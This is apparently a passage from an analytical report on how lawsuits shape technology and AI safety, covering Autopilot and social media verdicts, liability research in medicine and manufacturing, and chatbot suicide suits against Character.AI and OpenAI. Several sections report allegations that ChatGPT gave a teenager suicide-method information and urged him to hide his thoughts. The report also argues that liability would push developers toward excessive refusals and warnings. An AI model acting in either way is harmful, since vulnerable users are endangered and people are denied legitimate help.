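The Washington Legal Foundation wants the court to rule out punitive damages in strict-liability cases if a company followed industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if someone else was mainly at fault. The first rule would give AI developers a clear target, though possibly a low one where the industry writes its own standards. The second would reward real safety investment, but a company could try to satisfy it with a minor measure and extensive paperwork. The third would protect nearly every developer whose product shares control with a user, however much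 the developer knew about the risk, because people tend to give the human most of the blame.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicts that such verdicts will lead manufacturers to withdraw driver assistance. The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing or a camera, not that every car does. Tesla might therefore have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance, which the Chamber thinks would lead to more deaths.

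If a verdict leads carmakers to drop or restrict a feature, the number of lives lost depends on the feature. According to Axios, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but automatic emergency braking has proven benefits. A verdict that led carmakers to drop automatic braking would do real harm, but one that led them to restrict automatic steering might do little or none. Restricting automatic steering could even help if drivers now trust it too much.

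### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided a bellwether trial over social media. The plaintiff, a young woman identified as K.G.M., claimed that the design of YouTube and Meta's Instagram had harmed her mental health since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

This case was much closer than the one against Tesla. The jurors deliberated for nine days and voted 10 to 2, one vote more than California requires. A federal jury like the one in Miami normally has to be unanimous, so a 10 to 2 split there would have produced no verdict.

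Some of the difficulty may come from having to prove causation. Nobody doubted that the crash had killed Benavides, but a teenager's depression or anxiety can have many causes, and jurors have to decide whether a product was a substantial factor. Plaintiffs who blame a chatbot for a mental health crisis would face the same problem, though their chat logs might be better evidence than a record of hours spent scrolling.

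Under California's standard for punitive damages, the jurors needed more than a design that turned out to be dangerous. But the award does not show whether they were punishing the companies for continuing with a risk they knew about or for hiding it from users. A company could respond to the first concern by changing the design, and to the second by publishing what it knows or by studying the risks less so that it has nothing to hide.

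A $6 million judgment is trivial for companies of this size, and the one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages gives them little basis for a constitutional challenge. The threat comes from repeated judgments, as it did for the chatbot developer with a thousand claims. If the companies lost 400 similar cases at $6 million each, they would owe $2.4 billion, about ten times the judgment against Tesla.

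### The New Mexico verdict

In the same week, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit the state had brought under its consumer-protection law. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. News coverage often paired the two verdicts, but the New Mexico case was not a tort case. In a consumer-protection suit, the state can usually collect a penalty for each violation without proving that the company caused a particular person's injury.

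The New Mexico verdict therefore can't show how juries value injuries or divide fault between a company and a user, but it does show that jurors will hold a technology company responsible when its conduct doesn't match its public statements. A company can fix that mismatch by making the product safer or by promising less, which is usually cheaper.

### Why these verdicts cannot give a rate

Plaintiffs won one of three Autopilot trials, which is too few trials to estimate their win rate reliably. Even if the three had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 91%.

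These verdicts were not a random sample, because Tesla decided which claims to settle and the plaintiffs decided which offers to refuse. K.G.M. also came to trial early because it was a bellwether, and lawyers and judges may choose such cases because they are typical, strong or ready for trial. The results also depend on the facts of each case. A drunk driver made one Autopilot case easy for Tesla to defend, and missing data made another much harder.

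Tesla's first loss also changed which cases would reach a jury. By February 2026, the company had settled at least four more Autopilot suits, Electrek reported, so any it still takes to trial may be its strongest. Schreiber said after the verdict that he planned to ask the next jury for more than $1 billion. A higher demand might raise awards, as it did in mock-jury research, and higher awards might raise settlements.

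These trials are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it will. Since August 2025, developers can no longer reasonably assume, as they could before, that jurors will always clear the company if a careless user ignored its warnings. A company can be responsible for only a third of an accident and still face a judgment larger than the plaintiffs' entire loss.

No jury appears to have decided an injury claim over a generative AI product as of December 5, 2026. In the first such trial, jurors will probably hear that the user ignored a warning, as in the Autopilot cases, and have to decide how a long series of private interactions affected one person, as in the social media cases. The developer would have less physical evidence to dispute than Tesla did, but it would hold a far more complete record of what its product told the user.

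## How liability changed safety, paperwork and supply in other industries

Juries have barely begun to judge AI products, but doctors and manufacturers have faced them for decades. People who do much the same work have faced different risks of being sued, because state laws differ and some patients can't sue at all. Researchers have used these differences to measure how liability changes conduct, which mock trials and court statistics can't show.

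### Extra tests in medicine

Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, such as a scan they don't expect to help the patient. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) looked for it among elderly heart patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Over those years, some states capped damages or limited malpractice liability in other direct ways. Spending on heart patients in these states fell by 5% to 9% relative to other states, without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

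Kessler estimated in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* that the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. The reforms saved more money on patients with the less severe form of heart disease, for whom intensive treatment was harder to justify.

States that limit liability may differ from others in ways that also affect spending. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) makes a cleaner comparison using the military health system. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital. Their dependents can, and so can service members who receive care at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber used the dependents to estimate how military and civilian care differed for reasons other than the right to sue. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and service members had to go elsewhere.

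Inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients couldn't sue, a result that Frakes and Gruber called suggestive. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version, also reports that these patients received 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health afterward. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the figures could differ elsewhere.

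A test that does nothing for the patient can still help the doctor in court. Much of this care therefore resembles defensive documentation, though it costs more and occasionally finds a medical problem. Both studies may have missed small benefits, because deaths and readmissions are crude measures of health. They may also understate how much doctors change their behavior. As the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* points out, liability can lead doctors to avoid risky procedures. The money this saves would hide some of the spending on extra tests.

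Kessler argues that doctors order the extra tests because they don't pay for them, since health insurance covers most of the cost. Malpractice insurance covers most of what a doctor might owe an injured patient, and premiums depend only weakly on the doctor's own record. But no policy covers the time and distress of being sued. Kessler estimated that cutting the burden of legal defense by a quarter would reduce treatment of elderly heart patients by about 6% without harming them. Doctors seem to fear the lawsuit as well as the verdict, so more accurate juries would only partly solve the problem.

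Malpractice payments also had little to do with whether a doctor had been negligent. According to figures Kessler cites, only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence received compensation, and five sixths of the cases that ended in compensation showed no evidence of negligence. To many doctors, the risk of liability must have seemed the same however careful they were, like the flat 40% chance in the earlier chatbot example, which gave the firm no reason to take care.

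### Safer anesthesia

Anesthesia is the usual example of malpractice pressure that made patients safer. In the early 1980s anesthesiologists paid some of the highest premiums in medicine. Studies of accidents and malpractice claims showed that patients often died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen. In 1985 the Harvard teaching hospitals set minimum standards for monitoring patients, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards a year later. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure oxygen in the blood, soon became routine.

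In a 1989 review of the Harvard hospitals, the anesthesiologist John Eichhorn counted ten serious accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards and one among about 244,000 afterward. At the earlier rate, the second group would have had about three, so chance could explain the drop. Injuries and premiums in the specialty fell over the following years, but this can't all be attributed to liability, because a 1982 television documentary had also alarmed the public and the new monitors had recently become practical.

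The specialty was unusually well placed to respond by investing in safety. A few identifiable mistakes caused much of the harm, and a fairly cheap device could catch them. Insurers could also check whether a hospital used the device and charge less if it did.

### Research and new products

Manufacturers can respond to liability by developing safer products or by developing fewer. In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers, Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore found both responses. Higher liability costs were associated with more spending on research and development when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. For a company with average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15% on net.

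The study compared different companies at roughly the same time, so it can't establish that liability caused the research. Industries with many patents also had higher liability costs, perhaps because new products attract suits, a difficulty Viscusi acknowledges. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* is gloomier than the average effect might suggest. It argues that courts treat novel products too harshly and that very high liability leads companies to drop them.

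Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. They focused on large groups of federal suits over the same device, which involved 16 of the companies. In years without such litigation, these companies had about a 37% chance of applying to the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new product in an affected category. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Rivals in the same category also launched fewer products, but the decline was about half as large.

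The decline did not spread to the companies' other products, and launches recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. The companies kept filing patents, and a larger share of them concerned safety. Devices launched during or after the litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and a smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so some of the improvement could reflect lower sales.

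During a suit, companies' product launches dropped quickly and stayed low until the suit ended, whether that took a few years or ten. The time needed to design a safer product therefore probably doesn't explain the drop. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies worry about plaintiffs using a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. If that worry explains the drop, liability encouraged companies to invent safer devices and then discouraged them from selling those devices for about seven years, the typical length of the litigation.

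The study also found that additional reports of device problems made a lawsuit more likely when they appeared in a public database. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of certain devices send 5.8 million reports of malfunctions and injuries to a database that the public couldn't see, and additional reports there did not make a suit more likely. Public reports help injured people discover that they have a claim, which gives companies a motive to report as little as the rules allow. This supports Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages disclosure, although the device makers had a legal duty to report and the study did not measure whether they withheld any reports.

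### The withdrawal of implant materials

Vitek made jaw implants using a polymer from the chemical company DuPont, with about five cents' worth in each implant. In the late 1980s surgeons found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and in 1990 a large number of lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy. Patients then sued DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 suits and won every one that went to trial. Its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million, although its total revenue from these implants was a few thousand dollars.

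DuPont had prepared for such suits. Since the 1950s it had told buyers that its materials were not made for medical use and told them to rely on their own medical judgment. It often enclosed citations to research on adverse reactions. This defensive documentation presumably helped DuPont win in court, but it did not keep patients from suing.

DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, even those whose products, such as heart valves, had nothing to do with the jaw implants. Other companies did the same, partly because suppliers to makers of silicone breast implants had also been sued. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared liability. Many of the rest demanded that buyers promise to cover any legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so.

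Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, since problems with those products might have reduced interest in developing them anyway. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Implant patenting by American companies also fell relative to that by foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Patents for the polymers did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

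In 1998, Congress passed a law protecting companies that supplied materials for implants but did not design or make them, and patenting recovered four to five years later. This is some of the strongest evidence that liability can cause suppliers to withdraw, though patent counts don't show how many patients went without an implant or how many avoided a dangerous one. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract the benefit of fewer failures.

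### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s a growing number of parents sued over the DTP vaccine, which protects children from diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, because they believed its whooping cough component had caused brain damage. According to the Supreme Court in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011), manufacturers faced nine suits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The Court said the suits caused two of the three American manufacturers to leave the market, and that the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

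The price of a dose of DTP vaccine rose from well under a dollar to more than $11 by 1986. That year Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which sent most claims to a compensation program paid for by a tax on each dose. Families no longer had to prove that anyone was at fault.

Liability is a convincing explanation for the price increase. The economist Richard Manning compared DTP with a similar vaccine that lacked the whooping cough component and attracted few suits, and attributed most of the increase to litigation. Liability only partly explains the shortage of manufacturers. Companies had been leaving the vaccine business before the suits began, and the United States ran short of most routine childhood vaccines in 2001 and 2002, long after the Act took effect. Low prices and the cost of meeting manufacturing standards probably also kept companies away.

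Later research did not confirm that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. If the vaccine didn't cause it, no safety measure could have prevented the injuries parents sued over, and manufacturers could only raise the price or stop selling. Withdrawal was unusually harmful to other people because vaccinated children are less likely to infect others.

### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to the industry's trade association. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed liability. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally barred suits against the manufacturer once a small plane was 18 years old. Cessna resumed production within a few years.

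Cessna's return suggests that liability mattered, but the timing of the decline suggests it was not the main cause. Shipments had already dropped to 2,691 by 1983, so nearly 90% of the decline came before the national liability insurance crisis of 1984 to 1986. The years before the crisis also brought a deep recession, high interest rates and expensive fuel, and buyers could choose from many thousands of used planes. Shipments recovered to about 2,800 in 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure.

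Planes last for decades, so a manufacturer can face suits over its old planes even after sales of new ones collapse. If claims over old planes cost a company $50 million a year, it needs an extra $10,000 from each new plane when it sells 5,000 a year, but $100,000 when it sells 500. A new competitor with no old planes in service could charge much less.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in a 2012 study that a plane was less likely to have an accident once it was more than 18 years old and its manufacturer could no longer be sued. They concluded that owners and pilots took more care when they could not count on compensation. De Chiara and colleagues' model of a doctor who checks an AI system's output has the same trade-off, though a pilot probably has more control over the risk than most chatbot users do.

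### States without punitive damages

*The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi, 1998) tested whether punitive damages make people safer by comparing four states that did not generally allow them (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest of the country. If punitive damages deter dangerous conduct, these four states should have had more accidents.

| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Rest of the country |
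|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Deaths from medical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Insurance premiums per person | $988 | $1,002 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Viscusi found no consistent safety benefit when he controlled for factors such as income and the mix of industries. He concluded that states should abolish punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases. Viscusi disclosed that Exxon had helped pay for this research too, and Multinational Monitor (1999) linked the research to the company's lobbying against punitive damages.

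The philosopher David Luban objected that a company operating nationwide may take the same precautions everywhere, so the threat of punishment by a Texas jury could make people in Nebraska safer. Viscusi replied in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998) that he had chosen local risks, such as chemical spills and medical accidents, for this reason. He added that other state policies do change local safety, citing evidence that differences in workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, had large effects on workplace deaths.

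This answer is reasonable for a hospital or a chemical plant but not for software. A chatbot developer usually releases the same model in every state, so a comparison between states could find no effect even if punitive damages had made the model much safer. Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, also argued that these damages are a form of punishment, which can be justified even if it deters nobody. This is a reason to keep them, but it doesn't help predict what a developer will do.

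Viscusi conceded that no statistical test can prove an effect of exactly zero. By a rough calculation from his results, punitive damages could be preventing up to about 30% of deaths from medical mishaps without his comparison detecting it. Most accidental deaths also have little to do with corporate decisions that a jury might punish, so even a strong effect on companies might not be visible in the totals.

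Some evidence suggests that liability can make people less safe. Viscusi's later review cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked several state limits on liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting car accidents. Liability may have this effect by raising the price of things that protect people, such as medicines and doctors' services. But states that pass such limits may differ from others in many ways, so the link does not establish that the laws saved 24,000 lives.

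### Would AI developers respond the same way?

DuPont and the vaccine makers had little to lose by leaving the market, because the risky product earned them much less than it could cost. An AI developer that sells access to its model may be in DuPont's position. Suppose a start-up pays the developer $100,000 a year to run an app that gives advice on medicines. If the app injures people and the start-up goes bankrupt, those people will sue the developer. DuPont spent roughly $60,000 per suit. At that rate, two suits would cost the developer more than a year's revenue from the start-up, even if it won both. Galasso and Luo named AI as a field where this could happen, because harm is hard to predict and many of the companies building products are small.

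DuPont could truthfully say that it knew little about jaw implants. An AI developer has more influence over how its model answers medical questions, which weakens its defense but also makes it better able to prevent the injury. It could respond with better safeguards, whereas DuPont could only stop selling.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer's own chatbot. In the earlier example, one in 20 million health conversations led to a death. If one family in five sued and each claim cost $3 million, liability would cost 3 cents per conversation. A developer that earned only a cent from each would save money by refusing health questions. But people who pay for a general assistant may cancel if it won't discuss their health, so refusing could cost the developer much more than a cent per conversation. DuPont didn't face this risk when it stopped supplying implant makers, because its customers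 in other industries had no reason to leave.

Insurance encouraged doctors to order unnecessary tests, since patients and their insurers paid for them. An AI developer pays for its own testing, so it has less reason to run tests that only look good in court. But it bears only part of the harm from unnecessary refusals and warnings, because users lose time and useful answers. An AI equivalent of defensive medicine would therefore probably take the form of excessive refusals and warnings.

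For known problems, such as wrong answers about common drug combinations, an AI developer is in a position somewhat like that of anesthesiologists. The developer can measure the error rate, add a filter and measure again, and an insurer could ask for the results before setting a premium. This isn't possible for failures that nobody has identified, and insurers don't yet have decades of claims to show them what works.

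AI companies also replace their products much faster than device makers do. A developer that waited seven years for a suit to end before releasing a safer model would lose its customers to competitors, so fear that a redesign will become evidence should delay AI developers less. Frequent updates also make it harder for a plaintiff to present any one of them as an admission. But a verdict may concern a model the company retired years earlier and offer little guidance on the precautions its current model needs.

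Retiring a model can also end the risk, if it runs only on the developer's own servers. Published weights are more like old aircraft, because people can keep using them for years and the developer can't recall every copy. When American suppliers stopped selling implant materials, companies abroad could still buy them elsewhere. Users could likewise turn to a foreign or freely downloadable model if the large American developers stopped letting their models answer medical questions. They would then face that model's risks, perhaps with no company they could successfully sue.

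## What technology companies have done under threat of suit

Character.AI and OpenAI, which both face injury claims over their chatbots, changed their products long before a jury could hear the evidence. Meta has faced suits over social media for longer, and courts have made it hand over documents about how it handled research into the risks of its own products. These examples come from technology companies, so they are more relevant to AI than studies of doctors and device makers. But regulators and journalists were also putting pressure on the companies, so it is hard to tell whether the lawsuits caused their decisions.

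### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, many created by users. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with one of these chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, in Garcia v. Character Technologies. The judge later let most of her claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

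Character.AI announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* (2024) lists among them a response to messages about suicide, a notice after an hour of chatting and clearer disclaimers. Soon after two families in Texas sued in December 2024, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. It also promised parental controls that would show how long children spent on the site and which bots they talked to most, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Parents could see none of this at the time, and those who sued had not known that their children used the app, Dataconomy (2024) reported.

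On October 29, 2025, Character.AI went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would also start checking ages. Teenagers could still use the site to make videos and stories.

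The earlier changes were investments in safety, but this one was a withdrawal that affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company explained that regulators and others had raised questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If better filters can't remove a risk, they can't do much to reduce liability for it either. If each of these two million users brought in $5 a year, turning them away would cost $10 million a year, a little more than three claims at the $3 million each used in earlier examples.

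A bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that some teenagers might be at risk of self-harm if the ban took away an AI companion too abruptly, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy, and that the features that made users emotionally dependent remained in place for adults.

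### OpenAI's changes after Raine

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

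OpenAI published a blog post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as content blocking and users' access to emergency services. In September it introduced parental controls, which send parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use. *First Lawsuits Related to Impact of Chatbots on Mental Health* (2025), a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes the announcement of these controls as a response to the suit. In February 2026 OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. It had also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

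OpenAI did not ban teenagers. It probably had more to lose from a ban than Character.AI did, since many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, as Adam did at first.

Medical device makers may have held back redesigns during litigation because plaintiffs could present the changes as admissions, and OpenAI ran some of the same risk when it introduced parental controls. California doesn't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but the California Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that this rule does not cover strict liability claims. The Raines have also brought strict liability claims, so their lawyers might show jurors the controls as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. OpenAI introduced the controls anyway, which suggests that the fear of admissions is weaker where a company expects more injuries and suits if it leaves a product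 alone.

### Lawsuits, regulators and the press

The table sets the main changes beside the suits and the other pressures reported at the time.

| Date | Lawsuit | Company's change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Crisis response, one-hour notice, disclaimers | National press coverage of Setzer's death |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers, parental controls promised | Public criticism of the company |
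| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Planned safeguards published, then parental controls | State legislatures considering rules for chatbots |
| October–November 2025 | Several suits pending against Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Federal inquiry into seven companies, a Senate bill, news investigations |

Neither company could have designed its changes on the day it was sued, so both must have been working on some of them already, perhaps because they expected a suit or a damaging news story. The filings may have affected when the companies announced the changes more than what the changes were.

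Character.AI credited news reports, regulators, safety experts and parents for the age limit. Futurism noted that the company's announcement did not mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. Its chief executive declined to discuss the suits. The lawsuits may still have been a cause, since a company in litigation has a good reason not to say in public that the plaintiffs made it change its product.

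Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. It then announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, similar to those Character.AI and OpenAI had announced after being sued. Press coverage may therefore be enough to make a company add parental controls, though Meta was also defending hundreds of suits over social media and had reason to fear more.

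The timing suggests the influence of liability most clearly for the first round of changes at each company. The age limit came a year after Garcia's suit and one day after Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill on AI companions for minors, so political pressure may have played a larger part in it.

Neither company has published evidence that fewer people came to harm. OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, which means families used them. Even a large benefit could be hard to detect. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. Among two million young users, there would be about 200 deaths a year even if the chatbots had no effect. Chance alone would often move that number by 14 or more, so a change that prevented ten deaths would not be visible in the total.

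How a model responds to users in simulated crises is easier to measure, but a good score doesn't establish that real users are safer. Parental controls do nothing for adults or for teenagers who lie about their age. Character.AI's ban drew doubts about age checks as soon as the company announced it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

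### Settlements and the next wave of suits

Character.AI settled before a jury could decide whether its safeguards had been reasonable. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported the settlement in June 2026 and counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI. A settlement can compensate a family, but other developers learn from it that the company preferred paying to going to trial, not which precaution would have protected it.

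Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, five months after juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found against it. Those verdicts may have made further trials look riskier. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) called the settlement a landmark and suggested that it had only made the states more eager to sue. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages in their complaints. Florida had already sued in June and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

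The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They cite the age ratings it gave its app and its pledge, which they say it broke, to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also rely on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accusations are unproven, but if accusations like these succeed in court, developers will have a reason to promise less and to admit less about incidents.

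These are state enforcement suits, like New Mexico's against Meta, rather than injury claims, and juries might not decide all of them. The difference may have little effect on a company's budget, because the company has to defend both kinds of suit with the same records.

### The same records on both sides

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also cited its testing of the model, GPT-4o, before release and its published safety scorecard.

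Defensive documentation is meant to be used this way, though the testing may well have made the model safer too. OpenAI's lawyers can present the 100 referrals as a safeguard that worked, but the referrals could also hurt the company, because the Raines' lawyers can argue that a system able to detect a crisis 100 times should have done more than repeat the same advice.

Each side also accuses the other, in effect, of showing the court too little. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected portions of chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Even if a developer's logs are complete, a jury will mostly see excerpts that lawyers chose.

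The Raines' main allegation about testing is that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. The complaint bases the one-week figure on press reports. Other plaintiffs have made similar allegations, including those who filed the seven suits covered in Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) and a man who sued in June 2026, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

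Even if the allegation is true, the plaintiffs would have to connect the short review to the injury. According to the complaint, the team whose work was cut short evaluates catastrophic risks. More weeks of that work might not have revealed how the model would behave with a suicidal teenager over several months. Jurors may not draw that distinction, especially if they have heard another allegation in the complaint, that employees planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

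A second allegation is more worrying for developers that publish their results. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it also published a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, which included new results for the older GPT-4o. According to *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines' lawyers filed their complaint 19 days after the release and argued that the earlier tests had created an illusion of safety.

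OpenAI adopted the more realistic test before the Raines sued, so their suit can't have caused the change, although Garcia's might have contributed. If OpenAI had kept using the old test, it could still be reporting a perfect score, which looks like the trap Ramakrishnan described.

But the Raines fault OpenAI for testing too little before the launch, not for running the better test later. A developer that had tested long conversations in 2024, and fixed what it found, would have had a strong defense against that claim. The incentive to run better tests is therefore stronger before a release than afterward, when they may reveal mistakes in a product that millions of people already use. A developer might test new models thoroughly and not retest old ones. The two scores also come from different tests, and testers deliberately choose difficult conversations, so 26.5% is not the rate at which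 GPT-4o failed ordinary users.

The lawyers also use OpenAI's monitoring data, alleging that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ever ended a conversation. Running no such system would only partly protect a developer, because a plaintiff's expert could later run the saved chats through a similar detector and show what the company could have known. But that developer would be in a better position on punitive damages than one that had monitored its chats.

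OpenAI's written rules for its models have also become evidence. In July 2022 they required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. By the launch of GPT-4o they instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation", though also not to encourage self-harm, TIME reported. Edelson called the relaxed safeguards an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The change may have had a more innocent purpose, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. A company could defend that explanation more easily if it had recorded why it changed the rule and which clinicians it consulted. Such a record would partly serve to protect the company in court, but having to write down a reason can also expose a bad one before the launch.

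### Zuckerberg's email

On September 14, 2021, the Wall Street Journal published leaked research by Facebook, now Meta, on how Instagram affected teenage girls. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote to senior colleagues that "recent events" had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. After a court unsealed the message in New Mexico's suit, The Verge described it in *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*.

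Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with Apple, which "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". In a passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, he wrote that Apple left people responsible for what they did on its platform and so had not produced "a plethora of studies" on the tradeoffs. He added that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". Meta also reported more images of child sexual abuse than other companies did, and he thought this made the problem look worse on its platforms.

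The comparison with Apple is weak, as 9to5Mac objected, because Apple sells phones and runs a private messaging service, not a social network. But the email is unusually direct evidence that a chief executive saw research into harm as a disadvantage against competitors that did none.

This episode is much weaker evidence about liability. The leak and the news story came first, and the published passages are about criticism, not lawsuits. Ramakrishnan accepts that bad publicity can discourage research without tort law, and this may be an example. Zuckerberg also only raised the possibility of scaling back the research. According to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*, staff discussed outsourcing sensitive studies and disbanding some teams, but favored restricting access through a central group. Meta says it remains committed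 to transparent research.

Lawyers for New Mexico later questioned Zuckerberg about Meta's internal research at trial. The company has complained that such suits rely on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. The objection has some merit, since a company with thousands of researchers will have produced many alarming sentences. The risk of having those sentences quoted selectively in court would also make a cautious executive want fewer of them written.

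### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

Four other documents, dated November 2022 to July 2023, are more closely connected to liability. In them, Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers about their work. The first is dated about five weeks after the federal courts began grouping suits over social media and teenagers before one judge in California.

Meta gave documents to the District of Columbia, which was suing it under a consumer-protection law, and then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged, meaning they contained confidential legal advice that an opponent has no right to see. Judge Yvonne Williams of D.C. Superior Court ruled for the District in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025.

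Two of the documents contain advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third describes the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth concerns a presentation that researchers planned for Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, among other things, specifically to limit Meta's potential liability.

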